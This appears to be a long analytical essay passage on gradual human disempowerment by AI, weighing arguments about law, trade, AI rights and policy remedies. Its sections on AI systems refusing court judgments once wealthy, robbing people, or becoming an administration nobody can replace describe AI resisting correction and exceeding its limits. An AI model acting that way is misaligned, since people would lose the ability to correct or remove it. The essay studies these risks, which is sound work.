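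### Who would enforce the law?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed giving AI systems a stake in the future so that they prefer to work within human institutions. He compares people in an AI economy to pensioners whom taxpayers support, and he notes that American institutions dating from the 1780s now govern a company as powerful as Apple.

Kulveit replied that Apple is a weak precedent, because the government it answers to still depends on people's work for its power. He knew of few if any groups that had lost all their economic power but kept their political power. He also doubted that people could keep up with economic growth just by owning a share of everything. He thought that even if they could, a culture increasingly shaped by AI would probably persuade them to give up control.

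Pensioners may be a poor comparison too, since workers expect to grow old but no AI system will ever become human. Barnett partly answers this by arguing that AI systems will become obsolete and would want protection from newer ones. However, a rule against robbing obsolete AI systems would give them that protection without covering people.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a similar settlement. AI systems would have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computing power they need to exist. They would support the settlement partly because it protected them from one another. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI systems to want some kind of law, but a weaker reason to expect that law to cover people, as Alexander's darkest scenario suggests.

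Filan asked whether reputation could replace law, since a company that cheats its customers soon loses them. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups of people who deal with one another repeatedly, and that larger economies also need courts. Even then, reputation would protect people only if cheating them made other AI systems less willing to deal with the cheater.

Rulers have often robbed useful trading partners. Salib and Goldstein mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his debts to them came due, and that the Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. They use these cases to show that trade needs legal protection, but the cases are also evidence that gains from trade aren't enough to make the powerful provide it. A historian they quote says the Inquisition damaged Portugal's own commerce by making foreign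 merchants reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones.

### The conquest of the Americas

Europeans in the Americas could have traded peacefully but often chose conquest, depending partly on what they wanted. The Hudson's Bay Company needed Indigenous trappers to supply it with furs, so for most of two centuries it traded with them rather than trying to replace them. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro wanted gold and territory, which they could seize.

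Defenders of Barnett's view can reply that the Aztecs and Incas shared no legal system with the Spanish, whereas AI systems will have worked under human law from the start. The Spanish also benefited from local allies and from diseases that killed huge numbers of their opponents. A modern economy is much easier to wreck than a store of gold, so an attacker today would have more to lose.

The Cherokee are a harder case for this reply because they had gone a long way towards integration. By the 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory, but the federal government did not enforce the ruling. In 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died. Property law remained dependable for the settlers who took over their land, so denying legal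 protection to outsiders did not destroy it for everyone else.

The difference between the trappers and the Cherokee shows that Barnett's argument is in tension with Salib and Goldstein's model. In the model, people are safe because AI systems would lose valuable trade by destroying them. Barnett's retirees do not need to work, so they may have little to offer except their property. That would put them in the position of the Cherokee, whose land settlers wanted more than their trade.

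Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire does not settle whether AI systems would rob people, since they may not want to conquer, and developers can influence what they want in a way that nobody could influence Pizarro. But if people's safety depends on AI systems being unwilling to rob them, it depends on the systems having roughly acceptable values rather than on trade and property. Barnett hoped such values would be less necessary.

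### Building institutions or postponing the test

Gradual integration would create some of the institutions that people need. Courts would learn to handle contracts with AI systems, and regulators would learn to trace what the systems owned. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests going further by giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for, to bring them into the legal system, though it concedes that this looks risky and would be unpopular. If AI stayed moderately powerful for several decades, people and AI systems could each build a record of keeping their word, which would raise q in the model.

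That record would be hard to interpret, because an AI system that pays damages out of respect for the courts behaves just like one that pays because people could still switch it off. In the example with 10 per cent growth, AI systems that own 1 per cent of all wealth have little choice but to obey a judgment. A century later they own 88 per cent and may be able to refuse. Obedience in the early decades would therefore be little evidence of obedience later, when people would most need the courts to be effective.

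So integration by itself mostly postpones the test of whether trade, law and property can protect people. Institutions built in the meantime could still protect them if there were reasons other than habit to respect those institutions. AI systems might still need human work, rival AI owners might have so much to lose from a breach that they would help people enforce the law, or people might still be able to do serious damage in a war. Each of these would have to remain true as AI became more capable, and peaceful trade does not ensure that any of them will.

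## Whether a peaceful loss of human primacy would be bad

Suppose AI systems came to own and run most of the world without robbing or hurting anyone. People would be richer and healthier than today, but they would no longer decide how civilisation developed. Barnett thinks this could be a good outcome. His critics think people would lose something important, though they disagree about what it is.

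### What happened to the aristocracy

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) separates peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, perhaps to almost nothing, while they and AI systems coexist without catastrophe. He excludes cases in which AI systems impoverish people, make the planet uninhabitable or subvert the law until people have no rights.

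His main comparison is with the aristocracy's decline after the Industrial Revolution. He borrows it from *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a blog post that uses it as a warning, as Duvenaud does. Aristocrats lost their dominance within one or two centuries, even in countries where nobody overthrew them. Factories, canals and railways earned far more than farmland, and a newcomer could build an industrial empire from a small loan by reinvesting the profits. Landowners could afford to invest in the new industries, but it was hard to tell which ones would grow.

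Barnett accepts that people may fall behind AI much as the aristocracy fell behind during industrialization. But most industrial wealth did not come at the aristocrats' expense. Many of them invested in industry and did well, and others lived better than their grandparents even as their class lost its rank. Commoners gained too. In the discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Barnett adds that the aristocracy might have kept its dominance for several more decades by holding industry back, though few people now wish it had.

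### Where the comparison breaks down

Readers in that discussion disagreed about how well the aristocrats did. One said the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich. Another replied that this overlooks families who lost everything, such as the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Barnett can exclude those cases because he defends only peaceful decline, but then the comparison cannot show that a decline is likely to stay peaceful.

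Aristocrats could also join the people who overtook them. An earl's grandchildren could run a factory, marry into a manufacturer's family or stand for office. Barnett suggests that people might likewise join AI systems by uploading their minds to computers, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

A reader of Barnett's essay pointed out that commoners gained on the aristocracy largely by earning wages, and doubted that independent AI systems could do the same, because most employers would prefer AI that worked for them without pay and competition between copies would push any wages down to the cost of running them. Barnett replied that AI systems might earn more than that at first, because labour is scarce today. If the reader is right, the profits of AI would go to its human owners, who would become a new aristocracy instead of declining as the old one did.

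Barnett's point that one group can gain without another losing is correct about wealth but less convincing about power. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich, which lets both the researcher and patients do more. Illegitimate power over other people is different, because someone has to be subject to it. So people might keep everything the aristocrats kept and still be worse off in ways other than wealth.

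### Do the AI systems' own gains count?

The rise of the commoners was good mainly because it benefited the commoners. The comparison applies to AI only if it also matters morally whether AI systems get what they want.

Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that a being matters morally if it has meaningful preferences, whatever it is made of. He expects advanced AI systems to have rich preferences. He thinks they will probably be conscious too, because consciousness is widespread among animals and so is presumably useful. He sees no reason to treat a sufficiently sophisticated AI system differently from children, whom we let grow up, gain their freedom and become powerful.

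Schwitzgebel and Garza defend part of this position in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* with their No-Relevant-Difference Argument. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Some possible AI systems would not differ from people in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. The argument is hard to fault, but it does not show whether any particular AI is such a system.

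Another reader of Barnett's essay worried that an AI system might plan and negotiate brilliantly without experiencing anything. If such systems inherited most of the world's resources, there might be nobody to enjoy them. But people who wrongly denied AI systems moral standing could mistreat vast numbers of them, so neither granting nor denying that standing is obviously the cautious choice.

Developers also shape what AI systems want. A third reader joked that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet received legal rights, Anthropic could get them all back by asking nicely. Barnett compares training to raising a child, whose goals parents may shape until the child becomes a person with settled goals of their own. Bales (2024) goes further in *Against Willing Servitude*, arguing that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially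 troubled by the idea of AI that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its makers. If these critics are right, keeping people in charge by building contented servants might be seriously wrong.

But people could meet a duty not to build servants by building no such systems, or only a few, without giving AI systems control of the world. Parents owe a grown child its freedom, but they have no duty to have many children. The number of AI systems matters because they can be copied. One of Barnett's readers noted that if a state paid every AI system a basic income, anyone could bankrupt the state by making enough copies. Similarly, if every copy could vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win every election. Equal treatment therefore doesn't settle how much of the future AI systems should control until somebody decides how many of them there should be.

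### What comfortable people might still lack

Kulveit and colleagues object to relative disempowerment partly because people could no longer direct resources to goals they had chosen. People want more than comfort. They may want to keep a forest standing, end factory farming or leave Mars alone, and others may want the same resources for something else.

Growing richer would not always help people, since land prices could rise along with total wealth. If protecting a large forest costs 1 per cent of the world's wealth, people who own 99 per cent can easily afford it, but people who own 5 per cent would have to spend a fifth of everything they have. They would mind their smaller share less if the AI systems also aimed to protect forests, so how bad the loss is depends on how far the systems' aims differ from people's.

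A different objection would remain even if the aims were identical. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that person never does. Under this theory, a superintelligent AI with that power would make people unfree however kind it was. Sparrow compares people in that position to pets with kind owners.

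The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he argues that the freedom people would lose need not make rule by the right kind of AI bad. Such an AI would give people as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere for the right reasons.

Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, yet nobody would call the players disempowered. The coach acts for their benefit, which is what Luck cares about. But the players have also consented and presumably could leave, whereas pets can do neither. Luck is right if good motives are enough to make power legitimate, but if the people under it must also be able to refuse, the power of a benevolent AI that nobody could refuse would not be legitimate.

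*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and the AI might be better on every count. Handing over control might even increase people's effective control over what happens to them, as a patient gains by trusting a surgeon.

John Stuart Mill answered a similar argument about good despots in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought that people who had no part in managing their common affairs would become passive, and that their minds and characters would suffer. His answer is strongest against an administration that decides everything, and much weaker against one that runs the power grid but leaves people to decide about schools and parks. Some people would also happily give up politics, and Mill's concern for their characters may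 not persuade them to stay involved.

Finally, people's comfort might last only as long as the AI systems wished it to. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* doubted that superior beings would refrain from exploiting those who could not fight back, and implied that the limited success of veganism supported this doubt. Zvi accepts that people could lose control and still get a good future, but thinks this would be very hard to achieve, especially if they lost control by accident. The concern is whether the peaceful society would last. Barnett defines peaceful disempowerment so that AI systems never turn hostile later, so he and his critics can agree about the society he describes while disagreeing about whether anyone should risk trying to reach it.

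### Dean Ball's defence of human primacy

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, published by Hyperdimensional, that he despises the silent consensus that human primacy will end. Even in the happy version of that future, he says, people would be passengers in a very nice car with no say over where it was going.

Ball's first ground is that people built civilisation, including its morality and law, and are now its stewards. His second is that a citizen does not lose standing when a neighbour turns out to have better judgement, so people should not lose theirs when a wiser machine arrives. He does not rely on the claim that AI lacks real understanding, since AI has made progress on problems that defeated people for decades.

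Ball's appeal to history doesn't fully support his conclusion. An eighteenth-century duke could also have said that his family had built the estate and looked after it for generations. Ball also accepts that AI systems are in some sense heirs too, since they have read nearly everything people ever wrote.

His point about citizens is better, and it explains why competence alone cannot justify taking away people's vote. But the wise neighbour also has a vote. If some AI systems came to deserve standing, the same principle would support including them as equals, not keeping people above them.

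The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile article in a student publication, argues that Ball values human activity only because it is human, and that without an account of virtue he cannot explain why human rule is worth defending. It also reports that his remedies include restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and raises the question of who they would be. This second objection is more damaging, because humans could keep their primacy as a species while nearly all of them lost their influence.

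Ball also considers the objection that people do not control the world today. He made a version of it himself in an earlier essay, quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he wrote that there is no "we" who decides where AI should go. In the lecture he still holds that nobody steers the world from the top, but he adds that humans collectively have primacy over it because no other species seriously competes with them for resources.

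That answers the objection, because a market or a language can be wholly human without anyone being in charge of it. It also shows that primacy guarantees people little. Farmers under a military dictatorship belong to the dominant species but have no say in how they are governed. Similarly, under Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, humanity keeps its influence whether it acts through democratic consultation or the whims of one dictator. He leaves open whether some human disempowerment might be desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. The dictator's subjects could be much better off under a decent AI government.

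### An administration nobody can replace

Suppose an AI administration runs a country's courts, budget and public services. Every year the citizens vote on whether to keep it, and nine in ten say yes. Twenty years ago, a no vote would have brought back human ministers. Today it could not be carried out, because nobody of working age has run a ministry and shutting the administration down would stop pensions, hospitals and electricity.

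By the standards Barnett stresses, not much has gone wrong. Nobody has used force, the citizens are well off, and they approve of their government by a wide margin. Ball and Sparrow would object even if the approval were sincere. Luck might not object, as long as the administration interfered only for good reasons.

This approval needs to be interpreted with care because, as Bales observes, one way to exercise power over people is to shape their beliefs and preferences. An AI administration that writes the school curriculum influences the answers it gets each year. Human governments do this too, but their opponents have usually been able to offer voters a competing account and an alternative government.

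Even if the citizens judge correctly every year, they are voting only on the present. Suppose elected human governments are bad one year in five, and voters always remove the bad ones eventually. The AI administration starts out good, but each year it has a small chance c of turning bad permanently. The chance that it is still good in year t is (1 − c)^t, which gives the expected number of bad years below.

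| | First 100 years | First 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Elected human governments | 20 | 200 |
| AI administration, c = 1% | 37 | 901 |
| AI administration, c = 0.1% | 5 | 368 |

With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the administration is much better than elected governments for the first century and much worse over a thousand years. Citizens could be right to prefer it in every year of their lives and still leave their descendants worse off. The figures are invented, and they make human government look better than it is, because voters have sometimes elected people who then abolished elections. The comparison also weights all bad years equally. Even so, being able to replace a government is valuable while the government is good, because it could later become bad.

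Other AI systems might reduce the risk. Bales mentions that systems that cared about people could build institutions to limit the power of those that did not. That would lower c, perhaps a great deal, but the citizens would then depend on these protective systems as well as the administration, and could not replace either.

The judgement changes if the administration took over from a cruel dictator. His subjects could not replace him either, so they have gained good government without giving up any power they had. But they may have lost a later chance at democracy. Dictators die, and they need followers who may desert them. Spain held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco's death in 1975. An administration that never ages and needs no followers could prevent such a transition, although someone facing imminent arrest under the dictator could reasonably accept the exchange.

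It also matters which generation agreed. The citizens who first approved the administration could still have dismissed it, so their approval was a choice in a way that their grandchildren's is not. Nobody chooses the constitution they are born under, but people can ordinarily amend it, whereas these grandchildren could only say each year that they were satisfied.

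## Which uses and safeguards keep people in control

The citizens who could no longer dismiss their AI administration lost that power because nobody kept enough trained people to govern without AI. A society could use AI just as widely and still keep those people.

The amount of AI in use is a poor guide to how much control people have. A company might use one language model to find flaws in its software, tutor apprentices, decide customers' claims and buy supplies. It could stop the tutoring immediately but might struggle to return purchasing to its staff. An adoption survey would not show this difference, because it would count the company as one user.

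Four questions separate such uses better. They combine arguments that different writers make for different reasons. Nobody has tested the questions as a set, so they are a way to organise those arguments, not an established framework.

1. Does the system add to human decisions or replace them? Kulveit and colleagues list telling the two apart as an unsolved research problem. One practical sign is whether a person still forms a judgement that could differ from the system's.
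2. Can people withdraw it at a cost they can bear, counting the harm to anyone who depends on it?
3. Does it leave people bargaining power, meaning something they could withhold that the system's owner still needs?
4. Does it share a point of failure with other systems, such as the same model or supplier?

| | Human decisions | Withdrawal | Bargaining power | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
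| Vulnerability scanner | Adds, if people decide on repairs | Easy | Little change | Users may all miss the same flaw |
| Tutor | Adds, if pupils do the work | Easy while schools keep teachers | May rise | Serious if one model teaches most pupils |
| Agent that decides benefit claims | Replaces | Depends on the remaining caseworkers | Falls | Serious if many towns share a supplier |
| Autonomous procurement system | Replaces | Hard once suppliers and records depend on it | Falls | Serious if many buyers share a model |

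### The four cases

When a vulnerability scanner only reports flaws, the security team decides what to repair. If the team cancels its subscription, the team finds fewer flaws, but its software keeps running. If customers let the scanner install repairs by itself, they give up that decision, and one mistake could reach all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although no AI agent decided to install it.

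Of the four, only a tutor could plausibly increase people's bargaining power, by making them more skilled. That depends on how it teaches, since the software developers who delegated their work to AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned least. It also depends on whether anyone will pay for the skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon take over, even before it can, and a good tutor cannot prevent that.

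An agent that decides benefit claims does worse on every test, though it may help claimants more than a scanner or a tutor would. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a much simpler system that automatically accused people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. One set of faulty rules had affected thousands of people, but the state still had staff who could reassess their cases.

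Keeping such staff is expensive. If each of the 20 caseworkers in the imagined town costs $60,000 a year, cutting them to two would save the council $1,080,000 a year, while keeping ten would save $600,000. The council would give up $480,000 a year, nearly half the possible saving, to keep enough people to take back half the claims and train recruits. No rival council could undercut it, but an insurance company that kept a similar reserve might lose customers to a cheaper competitor.

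An autonomous procurement system chooses suppliers, agrees prices and signs contracts within a budget that people set. It might even have to judge bids for its own replacement. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies come to prefer dealing with one another because it is quicker. Human suppliers would then lose business.

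In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders. He promised tenders free of corruption, which would benefit a country with a history of procurement scandals. A government could keep much of that benefit at less risk by capping what the system may spend without approval and running purchasing by hand for a week each year. If the week went badly, officials would learn that they depended too much on the system while they could still hire people to do the work.

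These answers each concern a single use of AI. Even if a thousand councils each kept a few caseworkers, there could be so few jobs that nobody trained for them. The answers also change as staff retire or one supplier buys another.

### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole social systems with human interests. They emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

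*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. It also suggests tracking how complex laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These measures would complement the warning signs Boudreaux suggests for single institutions. Taking these measurements delays few of AI's benefits, so competition does little to discourage it. But companies hold most of the data, and nobody knows how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes critical.

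Sahoo gives the most detailed design, an index of human influence over culture:

C = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D.

P is the share of popular works that people make, S is the share of decisions about distribution that people make, R is the extent to which people deal with other people instead of AI, and D is the diversity of what AI produces. The weights w add up to 1. If any component fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators would review the AI systems responsible, and the companies would have to justify those systems.

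This trigger could miss a slow decline. If the limit were 5 points a year and the share of human-made works fell by 4 points a year, the share would drop from 90 to 50 per cent in ten years without a review. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each year's share with that of a fixed starting year.

Under Sahoo's scheme, citizens' assemblies would set the limits in 18-month cycles. Companies would release products much faster than that, so new kinds of cultural AI would have to wait for authorisation. A useful translation tool or companion might be delayed by more than a year, and people could meanwhile get a similar product from a country with weaker rules. To counter this, Sahoo proposes an international body that would reward strict countries with easier access to one another's markets. No government appears to have adopted the scheme.

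Kulveit and colleagues' second kind of remedy includes requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may do alone. They also consider restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, which would conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that such limits sacrifice benefits, and that companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them. Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 20 per cent chance of a $10 million fine. The expected penalty is $2 million, so a company that cares only about money will comply if breaking the rule would save it $1 million. If better AI raises the saving to $3 million, the same fine no longer deters it. Countries are similarly tempted to avoid limits, and those that adopt them could fall behind economically until the most powerful countries are the ones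 whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be mostly stopgaps.

The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. But in 2026 the EU postponed these duties until at least December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even then, an official could satisfy a weakly enforced rule by approving 200 awards an hour without assessing any of them.

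In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would set much stricter limits, permanently banning superintelligence and requiring government approval of advanced models. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The bill would delay any benefits that depended on the banned systems, and it calls for international agreements because other countries could otherwise build them. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have opposed legislative restrictions on the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

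### Strengthening people and whole systems

Kulveit and colleagues' third kind of remedy is meant to help people keep up with AI rather than limit it. They suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They would also require AI systems to produce work that people can understand.

Competition threatens some of these measures less than it threatens limits on AI. A council that used AI delegates to consult residents in a day might decide faster than one without them. Requiring people to understand AI's work is a greater disadvantage, since it could rule out a better drug or a cheaper power grid that nobody could explain. The delegates would also make people dependent on AI in another way. And Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave the state more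 exposed if AI had already shaped what voters wanted.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed giving people more influence inside AI companies. Under her framework, AI companies would need a public charter, renewed every ten years. They would have to bargain with unions and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define "AI company" and that she had not yet introduced it as a bill. Union rights at AI companies would also do little for workers elsewhere, such as a translator at a publisher that replaced her with AI.

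The fourth kind of remedy is still a research programme. Kulveit and colleagues want to learn how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. They say nobody has a compelling picture yet of what success would look like, so governments have nothing definite to adopt.

### What opposing forecasters agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published joint recommendations with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, the rapid-takeover scenario. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good because it brings immediate benefits, teaches people about AI's weaknesses and can support resilience. But they would not give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or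 government decision-making.

Their reason is that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in accordance with people's values and expectations. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also call for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they want governments to watch for rapid improvements in AI that companies keep secret.

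This combination fits the scanner and the tutor well. How it applies to the benefits agent is less clear, because a single award is a government decision but hardly a critical system. The rule is also better suited to preventing a takeover than to preventing gradual disempowerment, because ministers could approve everything AI drafted for them without ever formally giving it autonomous control.

The agreement covers only current systems, and the two sides still disagree about whether audits and other controls would work against systems far more capable than people. *AI 2027* expects these controls to fail, but says it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once researchers have rigorously shown the AI to be safe.

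Keeping people in charge of critical systems could slow responses to power failures or cyberattacks, and a company or army that ignored the rule might gain an advantage. So far, governments have done the most where they probably give up little. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement was not binding. In 2025, California adopted some of the transparency measures by requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers but does not require independent audits.

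### Taxing tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI developers usually charge by the number of tokens their models process. *Position*, published in March 2026, proposes a percentage tax on that charge. If the tax were 10 per cent, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold.

The tax would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so developers could not avoid it by moving data centres, and countries without AI developers would also receive revenue. Companies with revenue below a threshold would not pay. The tax would cover only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business supplied to another would be exempt.

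The exemption for business use avoids discouraging investment, but it weakens the tax as a response to automation. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would apparently pay no tax, although a student using a chatbot would. *Position* nevertheless presents the tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers.

Ending the exemption would help only a little. In the town, a caseworker who earns $60,000 and assesses 600 claims a year costs $100 a claim. Suppose AI needs $1 of tokens for each claim. A 10 per cent tax would raise that to $1.10, which is still far too little to make anyone hire the caseworker back. If she paid 30 per cent of her wages in tax, the government would lose $18,000 a year and collect $60 in token tax. The token tax is a share of what the employer pays for AI, however much the AI's work is worth. The government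 might recover more by taxing the employer's profits.

That is a serious limitation, because about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on tokens or revenue would still collect some money from them.

AI is also getting cheaper. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the average price of a million tokens fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*). Weekly use rose from about half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion, so weekly spending grew roughly 60-fold, from about $0.4 million to $23 million. At a fixed rate, a percentage tax on that spending would have raised far more money at the end of the period than at the start,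 while adding 82 per cent less to the price of each token.

A developer could avoid the tax by reporting fewer tokens than its model processed, claiming to have used a cheaper model, or concealing the tokens the model uses while reasoning. *Position* proposes that cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, count the tokens independently. If that failed, tax officials would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings.

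*Position* concedes that researchers have not yet made independent counting or standard amounts work, so governments would need inspections for now. Some developers also own the cloud service that would check them.

A customer could legally avoid most of the tax by switching to an open-weight model. These models account for about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26 per cent of spending, so their tokens cost, on average, less than a quarter as much as those from closed models, and the tax falls in proportion. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen to compare prices, but a company that ran an open model on its own computers would buy no tokens, so there would be no purchase to tax. *Position* suggests tracking advanced chips to find such companies, which would mean much more surveillance of ordinary businesses.

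The tax would make AI more expensive, and the people who could barely afford it would be the first to stop using it. Developers might also move their headquarters to countries with lower taxes. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, so small countries might need to act together. *Position* would limit the harm by delaying the tax until AI profits became very large. This delay is hard to reconcile with its warning that governments should legislate before they lose their reasons to care about citizens.

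A bill before the US House of Representatives offers a possible way around this, since Congress could pass it early and the tax would rise later. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that large AI companies would pay the greater of 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services. The rates would rise when unemployment exceeded 5 per cent, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Companies would gain less from misreporting tokens because of the revenue alternative. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could stay low while workers lost much of their bargaining power.

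The money would also come from AI, so protecting people would fall to the state. Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. The shares would give people a claim that did not depend on each year's budget, as long as the law protected it. Neither proposal appears to have become law by December 2026, and no national government appears to have adopted a token tax.

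### What can wait for more capable AI

Governments might do better to leave some problems until later if AI will soon be much better at solving them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, discusses when this is wise. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI greatly speeds up research. Forethought expects one to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

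Some work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, paying people to search for drugs by hand today is less worthwhile. According to the paper, there is also limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which would probably arrive late in the explosion.

Other problems arise before AI is capable enough to solve them. A politician or company executive might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control any better system that came later. People therefore need safeguards against such seizures in advance. Similarly, AI might become good at distorting public debate before it becomes good at protecting it.

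A problem can also arise late but be solvable only if people act early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the first rules on a subject may last. The paper gives the example of outer space, where the last major agreement has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. People also take years to train, so a council cannot wait for better AI before deciding whether to keep its caseworkers.

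Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country values a share s of future power at √s, so that each extra bit of power matters less than the one before. A guaranteed 20 per cent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of having everything is worth 0.2, so the country would agree in advance to share. Once it had won everything, though, keeping the agreement would mean giving up 80 per cent of that power. The paper expresses the hope that the United States and China could bind themselves beforehand, but it is unclear who could make the winner comply. AI systems that enforce treaties might help, but they might arrive too late.

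This kind of preparation usually delays fewer benefits than limiting AI does. The paper even recommends that governments remove procurement rules that would keep officials from using advanced AI advisers. Removing them could give officials better advice at a critical moment, but the same rules may also lead officials to ask, before buying a system, whether they could manage without it. A council could waive the rules for AI advisers and keep them for systems that decide claims or sign contracts.

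Early action also has a drawback, because people would be making long-lasting rules before they understood the technology well. Competition discourages it too, since a company or country that expects to win has little reason to promise to share. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that an intelligence explosion may never happen. That possibility matters a lot for an agreement about sharing power after superintelligence, but much less for training caseworkers, who would be useful whether AI transformed the town in five years or fifty.
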